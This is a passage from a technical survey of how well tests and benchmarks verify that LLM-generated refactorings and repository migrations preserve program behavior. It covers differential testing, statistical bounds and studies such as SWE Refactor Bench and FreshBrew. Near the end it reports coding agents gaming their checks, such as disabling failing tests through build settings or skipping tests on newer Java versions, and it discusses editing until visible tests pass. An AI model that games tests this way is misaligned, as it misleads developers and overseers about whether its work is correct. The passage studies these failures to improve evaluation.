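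How well these measures predict the detection of real bugs depends on which suites are compared. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods, each available in a buggy and a corrected version. A suite detected a bug if one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one. When the models wrote tests from corrected code, the correlation between coverage and the share of bugs detected was typically below 0.2 among suites by the same model. Coverage was more informative for comparing models. The number of tests in a suite was also a weak predictor of bug detection.

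Tests written from corrected code are the closer match to refactoring, where the old version is the reference. An agent therefore learns little by comparing the coverage of two of its own suites. Coverage figures can also leave out the worst suites. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports near-perfect line coverage for DeepSeek's suites, but this figure excludes suites that did not run, which was the case for 75% to 93% of the classes.

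### Taking the expected answers from the old program

A test needs an expected answer, and for old code there may be nobody left who knows what the answer should be. Michael Feathers, a programmer who writes about legacy code, proposed taking it from the program itself. In a characterization test, the expected result is whatever the existing program does, whether or not anybody intended it. In his recipe, which *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes, the programmer first gets the code running in a test harness and then writes an assertion that is sure to fail:

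```python
assert unique([3, 1, 3]) == "?"
```

The failure shows that `unique` returned `[3, 1]`, and the programmer replaces `"?"` with that value. Making the test fail on purpose also confirms that the assertion runs, and doing so would have exposed the problem in the Commons Codec test.

In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers regards characterization tests as descriptions of the existing code, without claiming that the code is correct. His reason, quoted from his book in *quote characterization tests* (alvarogarcia7, 2016), is that in nearly every legacy system, what the system does matters more than what it is supposed to do. Such tests suit an instruction to preserve behavior, but they also preserve mistakes. For example, a characterization test of `biosnoop`, from the previous section, would record the truncated command names, so a version that fixed the truncation would fail the test.

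An agent has to record the expected test results from the original code before it edits. If it generates them from its own finished version, the tests check for the new behavior and pass no matter what changed.

Differential testing skips the recording and runs both versions on each input:

```python
for items in inputs:
    assert observe(old_unique, items) == observe(new_unique, items)
```

Here `observe` gives the function its own copy of the input and returns everything in the observable interface, such as the returned list or the type of the error. Since the old program provides the expected outputs, the inputs can come from any source, including production logs, a language model or a random generator. Liang and colleagues' survey separates the source of a test's input from the source of its expected output for this reason. A language model can generate useful test lists even if it would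 predict the output of `unique` incorrectly.

Differential fuzzing is differential testing in which a program generates large numbers of inputs. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and alter them to make more, so they can reach code deep in a program without anyone writing a test.

Both methods require running two versions side by side. That is easy for `unique`, but a function that charges a credit card needs a simulated payment service. The tester also has to exclude or normalize anything that varies between runs, such as timestamps, or `observe` will report differences between two runs of the same program. Each exclusion narrows the observable interface, and the tester can't determine from the old code whether that exclusion is acceptable.

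### The 3/n bound

If the inputs are random, the tester can put a number on what remains unknown. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input is a counterexample. Then n independent draws all match with probability

(1 − p)^n.

The probability of n matches in a row falls as p rises, reaching 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this value of p is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p after n matches.

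For 2,000 inputs the bound is 0.15%. If real calls resemble the test inputs, up to 1,500 in every million could still give a different result. Lowering the bound to one call in a million takes three million matching inputs, and no number of inputs lowers it to zero. The 95% confidence level means that if the programs differ on more than 0.15% of inputs, 2,000 draws will all match less than 5% of the time. It does not mean the programs are 95% likely to be equivalent.

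The bound holds for inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" if it draws inputs as the software will receive them in operation, and "nonrepresentative" otherwise. Suppose a tester checks `unique` on lists of ten random 32-bit integers. Only about one such list in 95 million contains a duplicate, so a candidate that returns `list(items)`, which removes nothing, would almost certainly match on all 2,000 lists. The bound would be correct for such lists but useless to a developer whose lists contain many duplicates.

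Random sampling can also find a difference far sooner than testing the inputs in order. In the Pólya example from the previous section, a tester counting up from 0 needs more than 900 million runs to reach the first input where `stopped_by` and `zero` differ. But they differ on every input from there on, so the first random 64-bit number would almost certainly reveal the difference. Random sampling would almost certainly miss a difference that occurs only at 0, which counting up finds on the first run, so testers normally add boundary values like 0 and the empty list by hand.

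A fuzzer that makes new inputs by altering old ones does not sample independently, and its 2,000 inputs may all be variants of a few starting examples. The tester therefore can't put the number of runs into the formula, even though the fuzzer may well find more differences than independent sampling would, because it searches for code that no earlier input reached. The formula also doesn't apply to 2,000 tests that developers wrote by hand.

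### Editing until the tests pass

The bound also assumes that the candidate was finished before anyone drew the inputs. Suppose an agent tries 20 wrong candidates against the same 2,000 inputs, and each candidate differs from the original on a separate 0.15% of possible inputs. Each has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and an agent that stops at the first pass will submit that candidate.

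If the agent had written all 20 candidates in advance, a tester could correct for the selection by using 6/n instead of 3/n. But a coding agent reads each failure and changes its code in response, so later candidates depend on the test inputs. At worst it ends up with something like `lookup`, which can pass any number of visible tests, and then the passes give no bound. An agent can do this unintentionally by repairing only the case in the error message and leaving the cause in place for similar cases that the suite doesn't contain.

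Drawing new inputs after the agent has finished restores the 3/n bound, because the candidate can no longer depend on them. If one of these inputs reveals a difference and the agent fixes it, the next check needs another new set. Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish tests that guide an agent's revisions from evaluation-only tests, which run after the work is complete.

### Test results as a working definition

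Researchers who need equivalent programs for experiments face the same problem. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies whether coding agents fix fewer bugs after the surrounding code is rewritten without changing its behavior. It defines a rewriting rule as semantics-preserving if, on every possible input, the old and new programs return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same external effects, and either both halt or both run forever. It measures this by checking whether both programs have the same outcome on every test in the project's suite.

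Mahmud and colleagues checked 14 rules for rewriting code, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` and negating its condition. They applied each rule at every possible place in three Python projects with 12,994, 10,060 and 19,917 tests. No rule changed the outcome of any test. The researchers add that this is not a proof, since the evidence is limited to what the tests cover.

Their main experiment applied combinations of three rules to the benchmark's repositories without rerunning the tests on every rewritten version. The justification was that if each step preserves behavior, so does the whole sequence. That is correct for equivalence on every input, but the earlier check had applied each rule separately, to unmodified code in three projects.

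For rules this simple, the gap is probably small but not purely theoretical. One rule swaps the two sides of a comparison. Python evaluates the left side first, so rewriting `f() < g()` as `g() > f()` can change the order of printed output, unless the rule skips such cases. Agents' issue resolution rate was up to 6.7 percentage points lower on the rewritten code. If a few rewrites changed behavior, they might account for a little of that drop.

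### Why developers rely on tests anyway

Tests take little effort to run, and anyone can repeat them after the next edit. The proofs in the previous section took more work and covered restricted kinds of code. A test can also exercise a database query or a web page that no proof tool models. Feathers (2002) uses the term "test covering" for a set of tests that holds a code base's behavior fixed while a developer changes one thing at a time. He argues that without tests, developers don't know whether their changes make things better or worse.

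Before a proof tool can check equivalence, someone has to specify the observable interface and the permitted inputs. The existing test assertions are often the only place where any of this is written down.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of the unchecked methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth the time to test better. An agent that has only the test suite cannot tell those 30 from the other 71.

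## Experiments in which models refactor code

To measure how often a refactoring changes behavior but still passes the tests, researchers need a second check that catches more than the tests do. Simantika Dristi and Matthew Dwyer used differential fuzzing for this in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (February 2026). Their counts can be used to estimate the probability that a refactoring changed behavior despite passing every test.

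### Small Python programs

Dristi and Dwyer started from 364 Python solutions in three public collections of programming problems: 164 functions from HumanEval, 100 functions from MBPP and 100 complete programs from APPS. Six language models each rewrote every solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler and more concise, which gave 4,368 refactorings. Both prompts told the model to return the original unchanged if it couldn't safely improve it. The models answered each prompt once and couldn't run any code, so they weren't working as coding agents.

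The researchers left out 830 refactorings that didn't compile or timed out. They compared the other 3,538 with the originals on fuzzer-generated inputs, 2,000 for each function and 1,000 for each program. They counted a refactoring as non-equivalent if even one output differed.

GPT-4o had the lowest rate of non-equivalent refactorings, at 18.6%. Olmo-3 followed with 21.7%, Qwen-2.5 with 22.0%, CodeLlama with 26.2%, StarChat2 with 34.2% and Codestral with 35.1%. An unchanged solution counts as equivalent, so a model's rate may be low partly because it often left the code alone.

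The models changed the code's behavior at an overall rate of about 26% both when simplifying and when optimizing, even though simplification usually takes smaller edits. On all three collections, GPT-4o changed behavior more often when optimizing (19.7% against 8.5% on HumanEval), while Olmo-3 did so more often when simplifying (43.9% against 28.1% on APPS).

### The risk that remains after a pass

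The three collections come with their own tests, but 202 of the 933 refactorings that the fuzzer found to be non-equivalent (about 21.7%) passed all of them.

A developer looking at a passing suite needs a different figure, the share of passing refactorings that changed behavior. The fuzzer found no difference in 3,538 − 933 = 2,605 refactorings. If all of those passed the tests, then 2,605 + 202 = 2,807 refactorings passed, and 202 / 2,807 is about 7.2%. The same calculation works for each collection:

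| Collection | Tests per problem | Refactorings analyzed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent, but passed | Share of passing refactorings that changed behavior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 | 5.6% |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 | 6.8% |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 | 9.6% |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 | 7.2% |

APPS has by far the most tests per problem and also the highest risk that refactored code that passes them still behaves differently from the original. Its programs are more complex, the models broke more of them, and the extra tests didn't catch a larger fraction of the breakages. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the tests exercise the same paths through the code.

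The 7.2% depends on the assumption that every refactoring the fuzzer cleared also passed the tests. If some failed, fewer than 2,807 passed and the true share is higher. It is also higher if the fuzzer missed some differences, since matching on 2,000 inputs doesn't prove equivalence. The true share could also be lower, because the fuzzer relied on constraints from earlier work, in which GPT-4 inferred which inputs each function accepts and people checked its answers. If some of those constraints were too loose, the fuzzer may have counted differences on inputs that nobody would supply.

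The risk also depends on how often the model breaks things in the first place. If a model changes behavior in a fraction b of its refactorings, and the tests miss a fraction m of those changes, then the share of passing refactorings with changed behavior is

bm / (1 − b + bm).

With m fixed at 21.7%, this gives about 4.7% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Codestral. For a hypothetical model that changed behavior in only 5% of its refactorings, it gives about 1.1%. But m might be higher for a stronger model, because it may make fewer blatant mistakes and tests may be more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

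The 7% figure can't be applied directly to a current coding agent in a real repository. Most of the six models were old when the study appeared, and none could run a test and correct itself. The programs were also short and self-contained. Real code has more callers and more side effects, which may make its behavior harder to preserve, but a mature project may have a much better test suite than MBPP's three tests per problem.

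### Repair guided by the tests

A coding agent that sees a failing test will usually try to fix the code. Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026), in *RefactorAssist*, measured how much this helps on ten open-source Java projects, using 1,000 methods and their tests from each. They counted a refactoring as correct if it compiled and passed the method's tests. They excluded first attempts in which a tool called RefactoringMiner found no refactoring, so a model could not score by returning the original code.

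On the first attempt, the median pass rate across projects was 66.1% for StarCoder2, 73.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet and 80.8% for GPT-4o. The researchers then built a repair system around StarCoder2, the weakest of the four models. StarCoder2's pass rate over all refactorings was 68.4%.

The system first makes simple repairs without a language model. It restores imports that StarCoder2 deleted, adds missing brackets and patches obvious type mismatches. This raised the pass rate to 80.3%. The system then puts refactorings that still fail through up to ten rounds of repair. In each round, GPT-4o generates an explanation of the failure from the error log and the code changes, StarCoder2 rewrites the code, and the system runs the tests again. The pass rate reached 85.1% after one round, 89.7% after three and 93.4% after ten.

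The 93.4% may overstate how often behavior was preserved, because the system repaired the code using the same tests that measured the result. This is the problem of editing until the tests pass. The simple repairs are less of a worry, because restoring a missing import doesn't fit the code to any expected answer. But the last 13.1 percentage points came from rewrites made after the system had read the failures, and some of those may have fixed the tested case and left a similar, untested one broken.

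If the tests are valid, at most 93.4% of the refactorings preserved behavior, and the study doesn't show how much lower the true figure is. The system ran only the test class associated with the method, so it could miss a change that affected only other parts of the project. Cordeiro and colleagues could have measured the difference by hiding some tests from the loop and running them at the end, or by fuzzing the repaired code against the original.

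A repair can also pass by undoing the refactoring, because the original code passes all of its own tests. The repair prompt for StarCoder2 included instructions to keep edits small and preserve the intended refactoring, but the paper does not describe rerunning RefactoringMiner to check that a refactoring was still there.

The researchers also classified 300 of the failures by hand. The largest group, 24.3%, came from misunderstood context or invented code, and 15.3% came from incorrect or inconsistent renaming. Another 9% came from unhandled edge cases. The true share of edge-case failures may be higher, because the sample contains only failures that the tests caught, and tests often omit edge cases.

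### When doing nothing gets a perfect score

An agent that makes no changes preserves behavior perfectly. A refactoring benchmark therefore needs a second score for whether the agent refactored the code, and improving one score can lower the other.

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 large refactorings that people had made in 87 open-source repositories. On average, each changed about 92 files and 2,600 lines. The researchers wrote about 81 rules per task that search the code for patterns the refactoring should remove or introduce. The alignment score is the share of these rules that the agent's code satisfies, or zero if the code fails the test check.

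The agents received each task either as a detailed description of the refactoring (about 1,900 characters) or as a vague instruction that named only an area to improve (about 38 characters).

| Model | Detailed task: passed tests | Detailed task: alignment | Vague task: passed tests | Vague task: alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 69.6% | 87% | 7.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49% | 30.5% | 71% | 7.0% |
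| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 47% | 34.4% | 79% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 32.1% | 66% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 30% | 10.7% | 58% | 2.0% |
| Unchanged code | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All five models passed the tests more often on the vague tasks, but this is weak evidence of greater care because four of them also edited far fewer lines there. GPT-5.2, for example, changed about 630 lines on average, compared with almost 2,000 on the detailed tasks. When the agents had to write a plan before starting a vague task, the pass rate fell for every model except GPT-5.2, whose rate stayed at 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 66% to 57%, and its edits more than doubled in size. With only 100 tasks, each of these pass rates has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points.

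On the detailed tasks, GPT-5.2 passed far more often than the other models, although Thillen and colleagues report that it ran the tests less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the cases they studied, GPT-5.2 made targeted edits one at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across the repository. GPT-5.2 also reached the $11-per-task spending limit 14 times, and the benchmark graded whatever it had finished, so some of its failures may be due to incomplete work.

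The test check is more lenient than it sounds. The researchers ran each suite five times on the original code and five times on the human refactoring, then took the lowest number of passing tests and the highest number of failing tests. The agent's version had to pass at least that many tests and fail no more than that many. If the original passes 1,020 tests and the human version passes 1,000, the agent's version can pass 20 fewer tests than the original and still meet the requirement, as long as it doesn't exceed the limit on failing tests. The check also counts tests without tracking which ones pass, so a newly broken test can be offset by one that used to fail and now passes.

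A failure is also ambiguous, because refactorings of this size often rename or move things that the tests call, and a test that still uses an old name will fail even if the program behaves as before. The 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore measures whether the code and its tests still worked together, and is only an approximate measure of preserved behavior.

### Refactoring tasks that ask for new behavior

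*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) combines tests with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no requirements that a language model checks against the agent's changes. The benchmark, released in May 2026, includes 70 refactoring tasks averaging 18 tests and 17 rubric items each. To pass, an agent must break no relevant existing test, pass any hidden tests written for the task, leave the test files unchanged, and meet every mandatory rubric item.

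Every model would have passed 60–80% of the time if judged by tests alone. With the rubric included, the best result was 48.6%, for Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, running in OpenAI's Codex, reached 44.3% and 42.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 35.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 33.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.2%. Much of the difference between the tests-only and rubric results came from unfinished work, such as old definitions that the agent should have deleted.

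Some of the hidden tests check new code that the task asked for, so the models did not necessarily change existing behavior in the other 20–40% of attempts. In one task, from the load-testing tool k6, the agent had to replace two methods with one that returns a stored result when called again with the same input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed a hidden test in all three attempts because its new method recomputed the result on every call. It also left the old methods in place. The failed test shows that the new method was wrong, but doesn't show that anything users already relied on had changed.

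Another k6 task explicitly requires a change in behavior. The agent has to move some code into a separate package and increase a connection timeout to 10 seconds. The longer timeout is a mandatory rubric item, so an agent that strictly preserved behavior would fail. Raghavendra and colleagues describe the category as refactoring without changing observable behavior, but here the agent has to work out from the whole request that the timeout may change while everything else should stay the same. Developers write mixed requests like this too.

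### Newer models without test results

In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent models in these studies. Each model refactored the same 450 Java files from 15 open-source systems to remove code smells, which are patterns, such as overlong methods, that suggest poor structure. All three removed more than two thirds of the smells the analysis tool had detected.

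The evidence about behavior is much weaker, because the researchers did not run the projects' tests on the refactored code. They used static checks, which inspect code without running it. Claude Opus 4.8 preserved public method signatures in 94.2% of files, GPT-5.5 in 93.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 86.2%. A removed public method is a warning sign, since code elsewhere may call it, but a preserved signature is only weak evidence that behavior stayed the same. The set version of `unique`, for example, has the same signature as the loop.

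One of the static checks, which tests for the loss of important assertions and calls that report a failure, is hard to interpret. Exactly 257 of 450 files (57.1%) passed it for each of the three models. The identical counts are surprising because the models edited quite differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted a lot of code, while Claude Opus 4.8 split methods up. The result may depend on something in the files or the workflow instead of the edits, so the failures are not good evidence that these models delete assertions in four files out of ten.

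Waseem and colleagues treat the outputs as candidates that still need compiling, testing and human review. None of the five studies tested a model from late 2026, so they don't measure how often the newest coding agents change a program's behavior when they refactor it.

### Does the wording of the instruction matter?

None of these studies varied the instruction "do not change behavior" while keeping the model, the code and the checks the same, even though developers can easily add it to a prompt or replace it with something more specific.

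Dristi and Dwyer included the same safety condition in both of their prompts, so their results don't show what would have happened without it. They leave other prompting styles to future work. Cordeiro and colleagues varied the number of worked examples in their prompt but kept its definition of refactoring, which says that external behavior must not change. The median pass rate was 75.3% with no examples, 73.6% with one, 73.3% with three and 73.6% with five, and the differences were not statistically significant. The two forms of task in *CodeTaste* differ in how fully they describe the refactoring, so the task itself changes along with the prompt.

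*REFINE* comes closest to comparing instructions. On 150 of the files, it compared its full workflow with a direct prompt that asked the same models to reduce code smells while preserving public interfaces and structures relevant to behavior. The workflow preserved public signatures in 92.0% of cases, compared with 75.1% for the direct prompt. The workflow also added a plan, automatic checks and retries, so the improvement can't be attributed to wording. The direct prompt did better on the doubtful assertion check, with 100% against 58.0%.

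An experiment on the wording of instructions could reuse Dristi and Dwyer's programs and fuzzer. One group of prompts would ask only for a simplification, another would add "do not change behavior", and a third would list what must stay the same, such as the order of results and the type of each error. The researchers would also have to count how often each model returned the code unchanged, because a stricter instruction might reduce behavior changes only by making the model attempt fewer refactorings.

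## Experiments in which agents migrate whole repositories

Unlike refactoring, a migration changes a program's language, libraries or platform. The agent has to reproduce whatever the old language, library or platform did automatically, such as the way a web framework formats errors or interprets parameters. *SWE Refactor Bench*, released in August 2026, tests whether agents can do this for 20 open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib.

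Each task changes one part of a project's technology stack. Seven tasks replace the programming language, for example by rewriting a C text parser in Rust. Seven replace the framework, three replace the platform the program runs on, and three replace the build tool. The agent receives the working original, the tools for both stacks and written requirements. It then works alone, without internet access, under a time limit that ranges from 6 to 30 hours depending on the task. It can run the original any number of times.

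### Why an untouched repository gets full marks

In a correct migration, the new stack must build the program, and the old stack must be gone from the repository and from everything the build uses. The new program must also give the same observations as the original (the condition O(N) = O(P) from the first section). The researchers chose O separately for each task. It may include a command's output and exit status, the functions a library exports, a server's responses, or the files an installer creates.

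An agent that returns a repository unchanged preserves its behavior without migrating anything. Tests of behavior don't measure migration, so the unchanged repository gets a full score, as unchanged code did in *CodeTaste*.

More tests would not help. The researchers made each check by running the original P on an input x and storing the result, as in a characterization test. A submission N passes the check if

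N(x) = P(x).

When N is the original itself, this becomes P(x) = P(x), which holds for every x, however many checks the suite has. The researchers rely on this when they screen tasks. They score the original against itself and reject the task unless every group of checks passes completely, which also exposes checks whose results vary between runs. Adding a check can lower the score only of a repository that behaves differently, so a longer suite makes leaving the original unchanged look better by comparison.

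Bug-fixing benchmarks avoid the problem because at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it. A migration could also have such a test, such as one that fails if the build calls a C compiler. But that test would check how the program is built, not its behavior, so it would be evidence only for the first condition.

Agents can also take shortcuts that look more like real work. They can copy a C file and change its suffix, or write a thin layer of Rust that forwards every call to the old C code. Both shortcuts pass any test of behavior, so someone has to read the code to reject them.

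### A migration audit, recorded checks and six verifiers

*SWE Refactor Bench* therefore begins with a migration audit. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the old and new code and answers questions written for that project, such as whether any C remains in the build. It must cite evidence for every failure. It judges each question three times, and the submission fails if the majority verdict on any question is a failure.

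The second stage runs the recorded checks, which total 130,118 across the 20 tasks. The migrating agent never sees them, and a single wrong result is enough to fail.

Submissions that pass both stages go to six further coding agents, called verifiers. Each gets the old and new code and has one hour to find something that the original does and the migration does not. Five verifiers get an assigned area, such as a set of web addresses or the installed files, and the sixth may look anywhere. A difference counts only if the verifier submits a test that passes on the original and fails on the migration, and the difference appears again in three repeat runs. This is differential testing by agents that choose their inputs after reading both programs.

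A submission that passes the first two stages gets 40 points out of 100, plus 10 for each verifier that finds nothing. Any other submission scores zero.

### From 520 runs to 28 acceptances

The researchers tested eight models, several of them at different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. This made 26 configurations, and each attempted every task once, for 520 runs. The first two stages divided the runs as follows:

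| | Passed every recorded check | Failed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the migration audit | 88 | 252 |
| Failed the migration audit | 30 | 150 |

Of the 118 runs that passed every check, 30 failed the audit, so a benchmark that used only the checks would have given them full marks. The opposite failure, in which the agent carried out the migration but changed some recorded behavior, was far more common and occurred in 252 runs.

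Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks and 36% passed at least 99.9%, but only 26% passed them all. Eighteen runs failed exactly one check.

The verifiers then found a counterexample for 60 of the 88 runs that had met both earlier conditions. The median time to find one was 17 minutes. None of the six verifiers found a counterexample for the other 28 runs, 5.4% of the total, so these counted as accepted.

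About 68% of the migrations that passed every recorded check still had a demonstrable difference in behavior. The estimate for the small Python refactorings in the previous section was about 7%. The two figures are not directly comparable. The migrated programs are much larger, so they have many more places where they can differ, and the verifiers read the code to find weak points, while the fuzzer generated inputs automatically. The 68% is also a share of migrations, so it doesn't measure how often a user would run into a difference.

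The results depended strongly on what the agent had to replace:

| What changes | Runs | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Also survived all verifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build tool | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |

When agents rewrote a program in another language, 88 of the 100 migrations that passed the audit failed the recorded checks. When agents changed the build tool, 34 migrations, more than half, passed the checks, but the verifiers found differences in 28 of them. According to the researchers, a new build tool leaves most of the program's own code alone, so the remaining differences tend to lie outside what the fixed checks cover. A developer who changes build tools and sees every test pass therefore has weaker evidence that behavior is preserved than the pass rate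 suggests.

### The differences that the checks and verifiers found

One task moves Conduit, a demonstration website, from the framework Vue to React. In the original, a browser that opens `/` ends up at `/#/`, because the site keeps the address of the current page after the `#`. In several React versions, the browser stays at `/`, which according to the researchers breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site. A recorded check detected the difference. Runs by four different models failed only this check out of 21,769. The difference was easy to anticipate, since opening the original's home page and recording the address gives the expected result.

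A recorded check also caught a mistake that agents made when they moved PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library, to a new build tool. The package worked, but its long description was empty, so its page on the Python package index would have been blank. Of the 381 checks, five models failed only this one.

Only a verifier found the difference in behavior between the original and migrated versions of ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages. The server chooses between two upload handlers by reading the request's `Content-Type` header. The original cuts off the header's value at the first space or semicolon, while the migrated version cuts it off only at a semicolon. If a client writes `multipart/form-data ; boundary=...`, with a space before the semicolon, the migrated version keeps that space and sends the request to a different handler. The original's rule came from the old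 web framework, Gin, and whoever wrote the checks didn't know it existed.

The go-yaml library, written in Go, reads YAML, a format common in configuration files. It treats the value `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a timestamp, although the value has a comma where most people would write a decimal point. One migration to the language Zig treats the same value as ordinary text, and again only a verifier detected the difference. Go-yaml passes dates to Go's standard library, which accepts the comma, so an agent could translate go-yaml's own code faithfully and still lose this behavior.

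The third difference that the checks missed was in SQLite. In one of its modes, SQLite first writes changes to a log, in a file ending in `-wal`, and keeps a companion file ending in `-shm`. If a program copies the log back into the database and switches to another mode, the original SQLite deletes both files. A version migrated to WebAssembly, a portable format for running programs, deleted only the `-wal` file. To catch this with a recorded check, somebody would have had to think of that sequence of operations and then list the files left in the directory.

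The researchers write that checks like these three can't be fixed in advance. That is true for someone who doesn't yet know about the differences. Any of the three could now be added to the recorded suite, but the next migration might differ somewhere else. A verifier has the advantage of running after the migration is finished, when it can look for places where the two programs' code disagrees.

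### Would a user care?

The researchers treat every confirmed difference as decisive, because some program or person may depend on the old behavior. The broken bookmarks and the blank package page support this view, since both would be visible soon after release and both occurred in migrations that passed all but one of the checks.

The other three are less clear. The extra space matters only if some client sends it, and the leftover file may just be clutter unless another program looks for it. The timestamp may be worse for the few people it affects, because a date turns into text without an error message.

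The researchers ruled out some differences beforehand. For the C parser, they allowed the verifiers to search fifteen areas and forbade eleven others, including the internal layout of data structures and faults also present in the original. Within the permitted areas, a rare oddity counts as much as a failure on every request. So although all 60 rejected migrations differ from their originals, some might be good enough for a particular developer, who would have to decide which differences matter.

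The 28 accepted migrations are not proven equivalent either. Two of the six verifiers used Claude Opus 5, and each found counterexamples for more than half of the submissions. The other four used weaker models and found them for 22–26%. Without the two Opus 5 verifiers, the benchmark would have accepted 46 submissions instead of 28. Verifiers that found no counterexample stopped after a median of 33 minutes, out of the hour they were allowed.

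### How far to trust the rankings

Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest reasoning setting came first, with 5 acceptances in 20 tasks and a score of 47.0. The same model had 2, 2, 4 and 3 acceptances at its other four settings. It attempted each task only once per setting, so luck may explain much of this variation. If the 20 tasks were a random sample, 5 acceptances would be compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 9% to 49%.

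The comparison uses each model's best configuration, which favors models tested in several. Claude Opus 5 had an acceptance rate of 25% in its best configuration but 16% across all five. Kimi K3, tested in only one, had 2 acceptances in 20. Claude Opus 5 still looks strongest, since it produced 16 of the 28 accepted migrations, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The 520 attempts also cover only 20 tasks, with 26 attempts at each. Thirteen of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Two others, an 803-line upload server and the change of build tool for PyCryptodome, account for 15 of the 28 acceptances. A different choice of projects could have given a much higher or lower acceptance rate.

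All-or-nothing scoring makes the tasks hard to compare because the number of recorded checks per task ranges from 113 to 21,769. If each check failed independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a migration would pass all 381 checks for PyCryptodome about 96% of the time, but all 21,769 for Conduit only about 11% of the time. Real checks aren't independent, since one mistake can fail hundreds of them, but work of the same quality is still less likely to pass a larger suite.

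One argument for the strict rule is that averaging would let a migration that breaks one important function earn almost full marks by passing thousands of easy checks. But under the strict rule, a program can score zero because it barely runs or because it has an empty description field, so the pass rates are a useful supplement. At its best setting, Claude Opus 5 passed an average of 92.8% of the checks, while Kimi K3, which scored much lower under the strict rule, passed 93.9%.

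Five of the 30 runs that passed every check but failed the audit were attempts to move the C parser to Rust. They had removed C from the source and the build, but they failed because the Rust copied the C program statement by statement, including its manual memory management, and so didn't gain the safety that is the usual reason for choosing Rust. It is sensible to demand that safety of a migration, but the first condition as stated requires only that the old stack be gone, so it is misleading to say that those five agents skipped the work.

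Two outside software researchers judged 156 of the runs using the same questions, without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model's verdict was stricter, and 12 of those 14 runs failed the recorded checks anyway. Errors in the audit therefore probably had little effect on which migrations the benchmark accepted.

### Migrations that lose their tests

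An agent can't succeed by leaving the code unchanged when the original can't run on the new platform. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) collects 228 Java projects that build and pass their tests on Java 8 but fail to build on Java 17. However, the agent might change the tests.

A migration succeeds in this benchmark if the project compiles, all the original tests pass, and line coverage (the percentage of code lines that the tests run) drops by no more than 5 percentage points. The coverage rule is meant to catch agents that delete a failing test or the code it tests. Every project began with at least 50% coverage, since a drop means little if the tests never ran most of the code.

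The researchers chose the limit after examining 50 migration attempts and sorting them as legitimate or as attempts to game the result. Coverage fell by less than 2.5% in the legitimate migrations. Drops above 5% consistently came from gaming, so the rule is unlikely to flag honest work. But it misses the many gamed migrations with smaller drops, which coverage alone could not separate from legitimate ones. In a 10,000-line project, an agent could stop the tests from reaching 500 lines and still pass.

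The coverage rule still lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the models tested, passed the tests in 63.2% of projects when moving them to Java 17, but only 52.3% also satisfied the coverage rule, so roughly one in six of its passing migrations failed on coverage. For o3-mini the figures were 36.9% and 27.8%, a loss of about one in four. These are 2025 models with one run each, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. They do show that a sizable share of passing migrations can fail the coverage rule when the agent can edit the project that defines the build.

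The agents' instructions included the sentence "You cannot delete or comment-out tests." Two agents followed the wording of this rule but defeated its purpose. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings so that two failing tests no longer ran. In another, GPT-4.1 added a condition that skipped a test on newer versions of Java.

In a third case, the agent hadn't changed the tests. After o3-mini updated a project's libraries, a component that tracks order shipments could no longer start. The application caught the error and logged it, so the test finished normally and the build passed. Coverage dropped because the component's code never ran. May and colleagues count this as gaming too, although the agent could equally have relied on the build result without reading the log.

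Coverage helped here because the broken code stopped running. It would not help with the ChartMuseum header or the go-yaml timestamp, because the tests can run the same lines as before without including the unusual input.

### Checking against a published result

*XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) judges migrated code against evidence that existed before any agent started work. Agents must move machine-learning code from PyTorch on graphics processors to JAX, another framework, on Google's TPU chips. The new version may not use PyTorch, so an agent can't succeed by returning the original. The researchers run the finished code on a fresh machine and compare one number, such as a model's accuracy after training, with a target, usually the original project's published result. The agent never learns the target. If its first attempt fails, it finds out which experiment the researchers run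 and may then edit only the script that starts that experiment.

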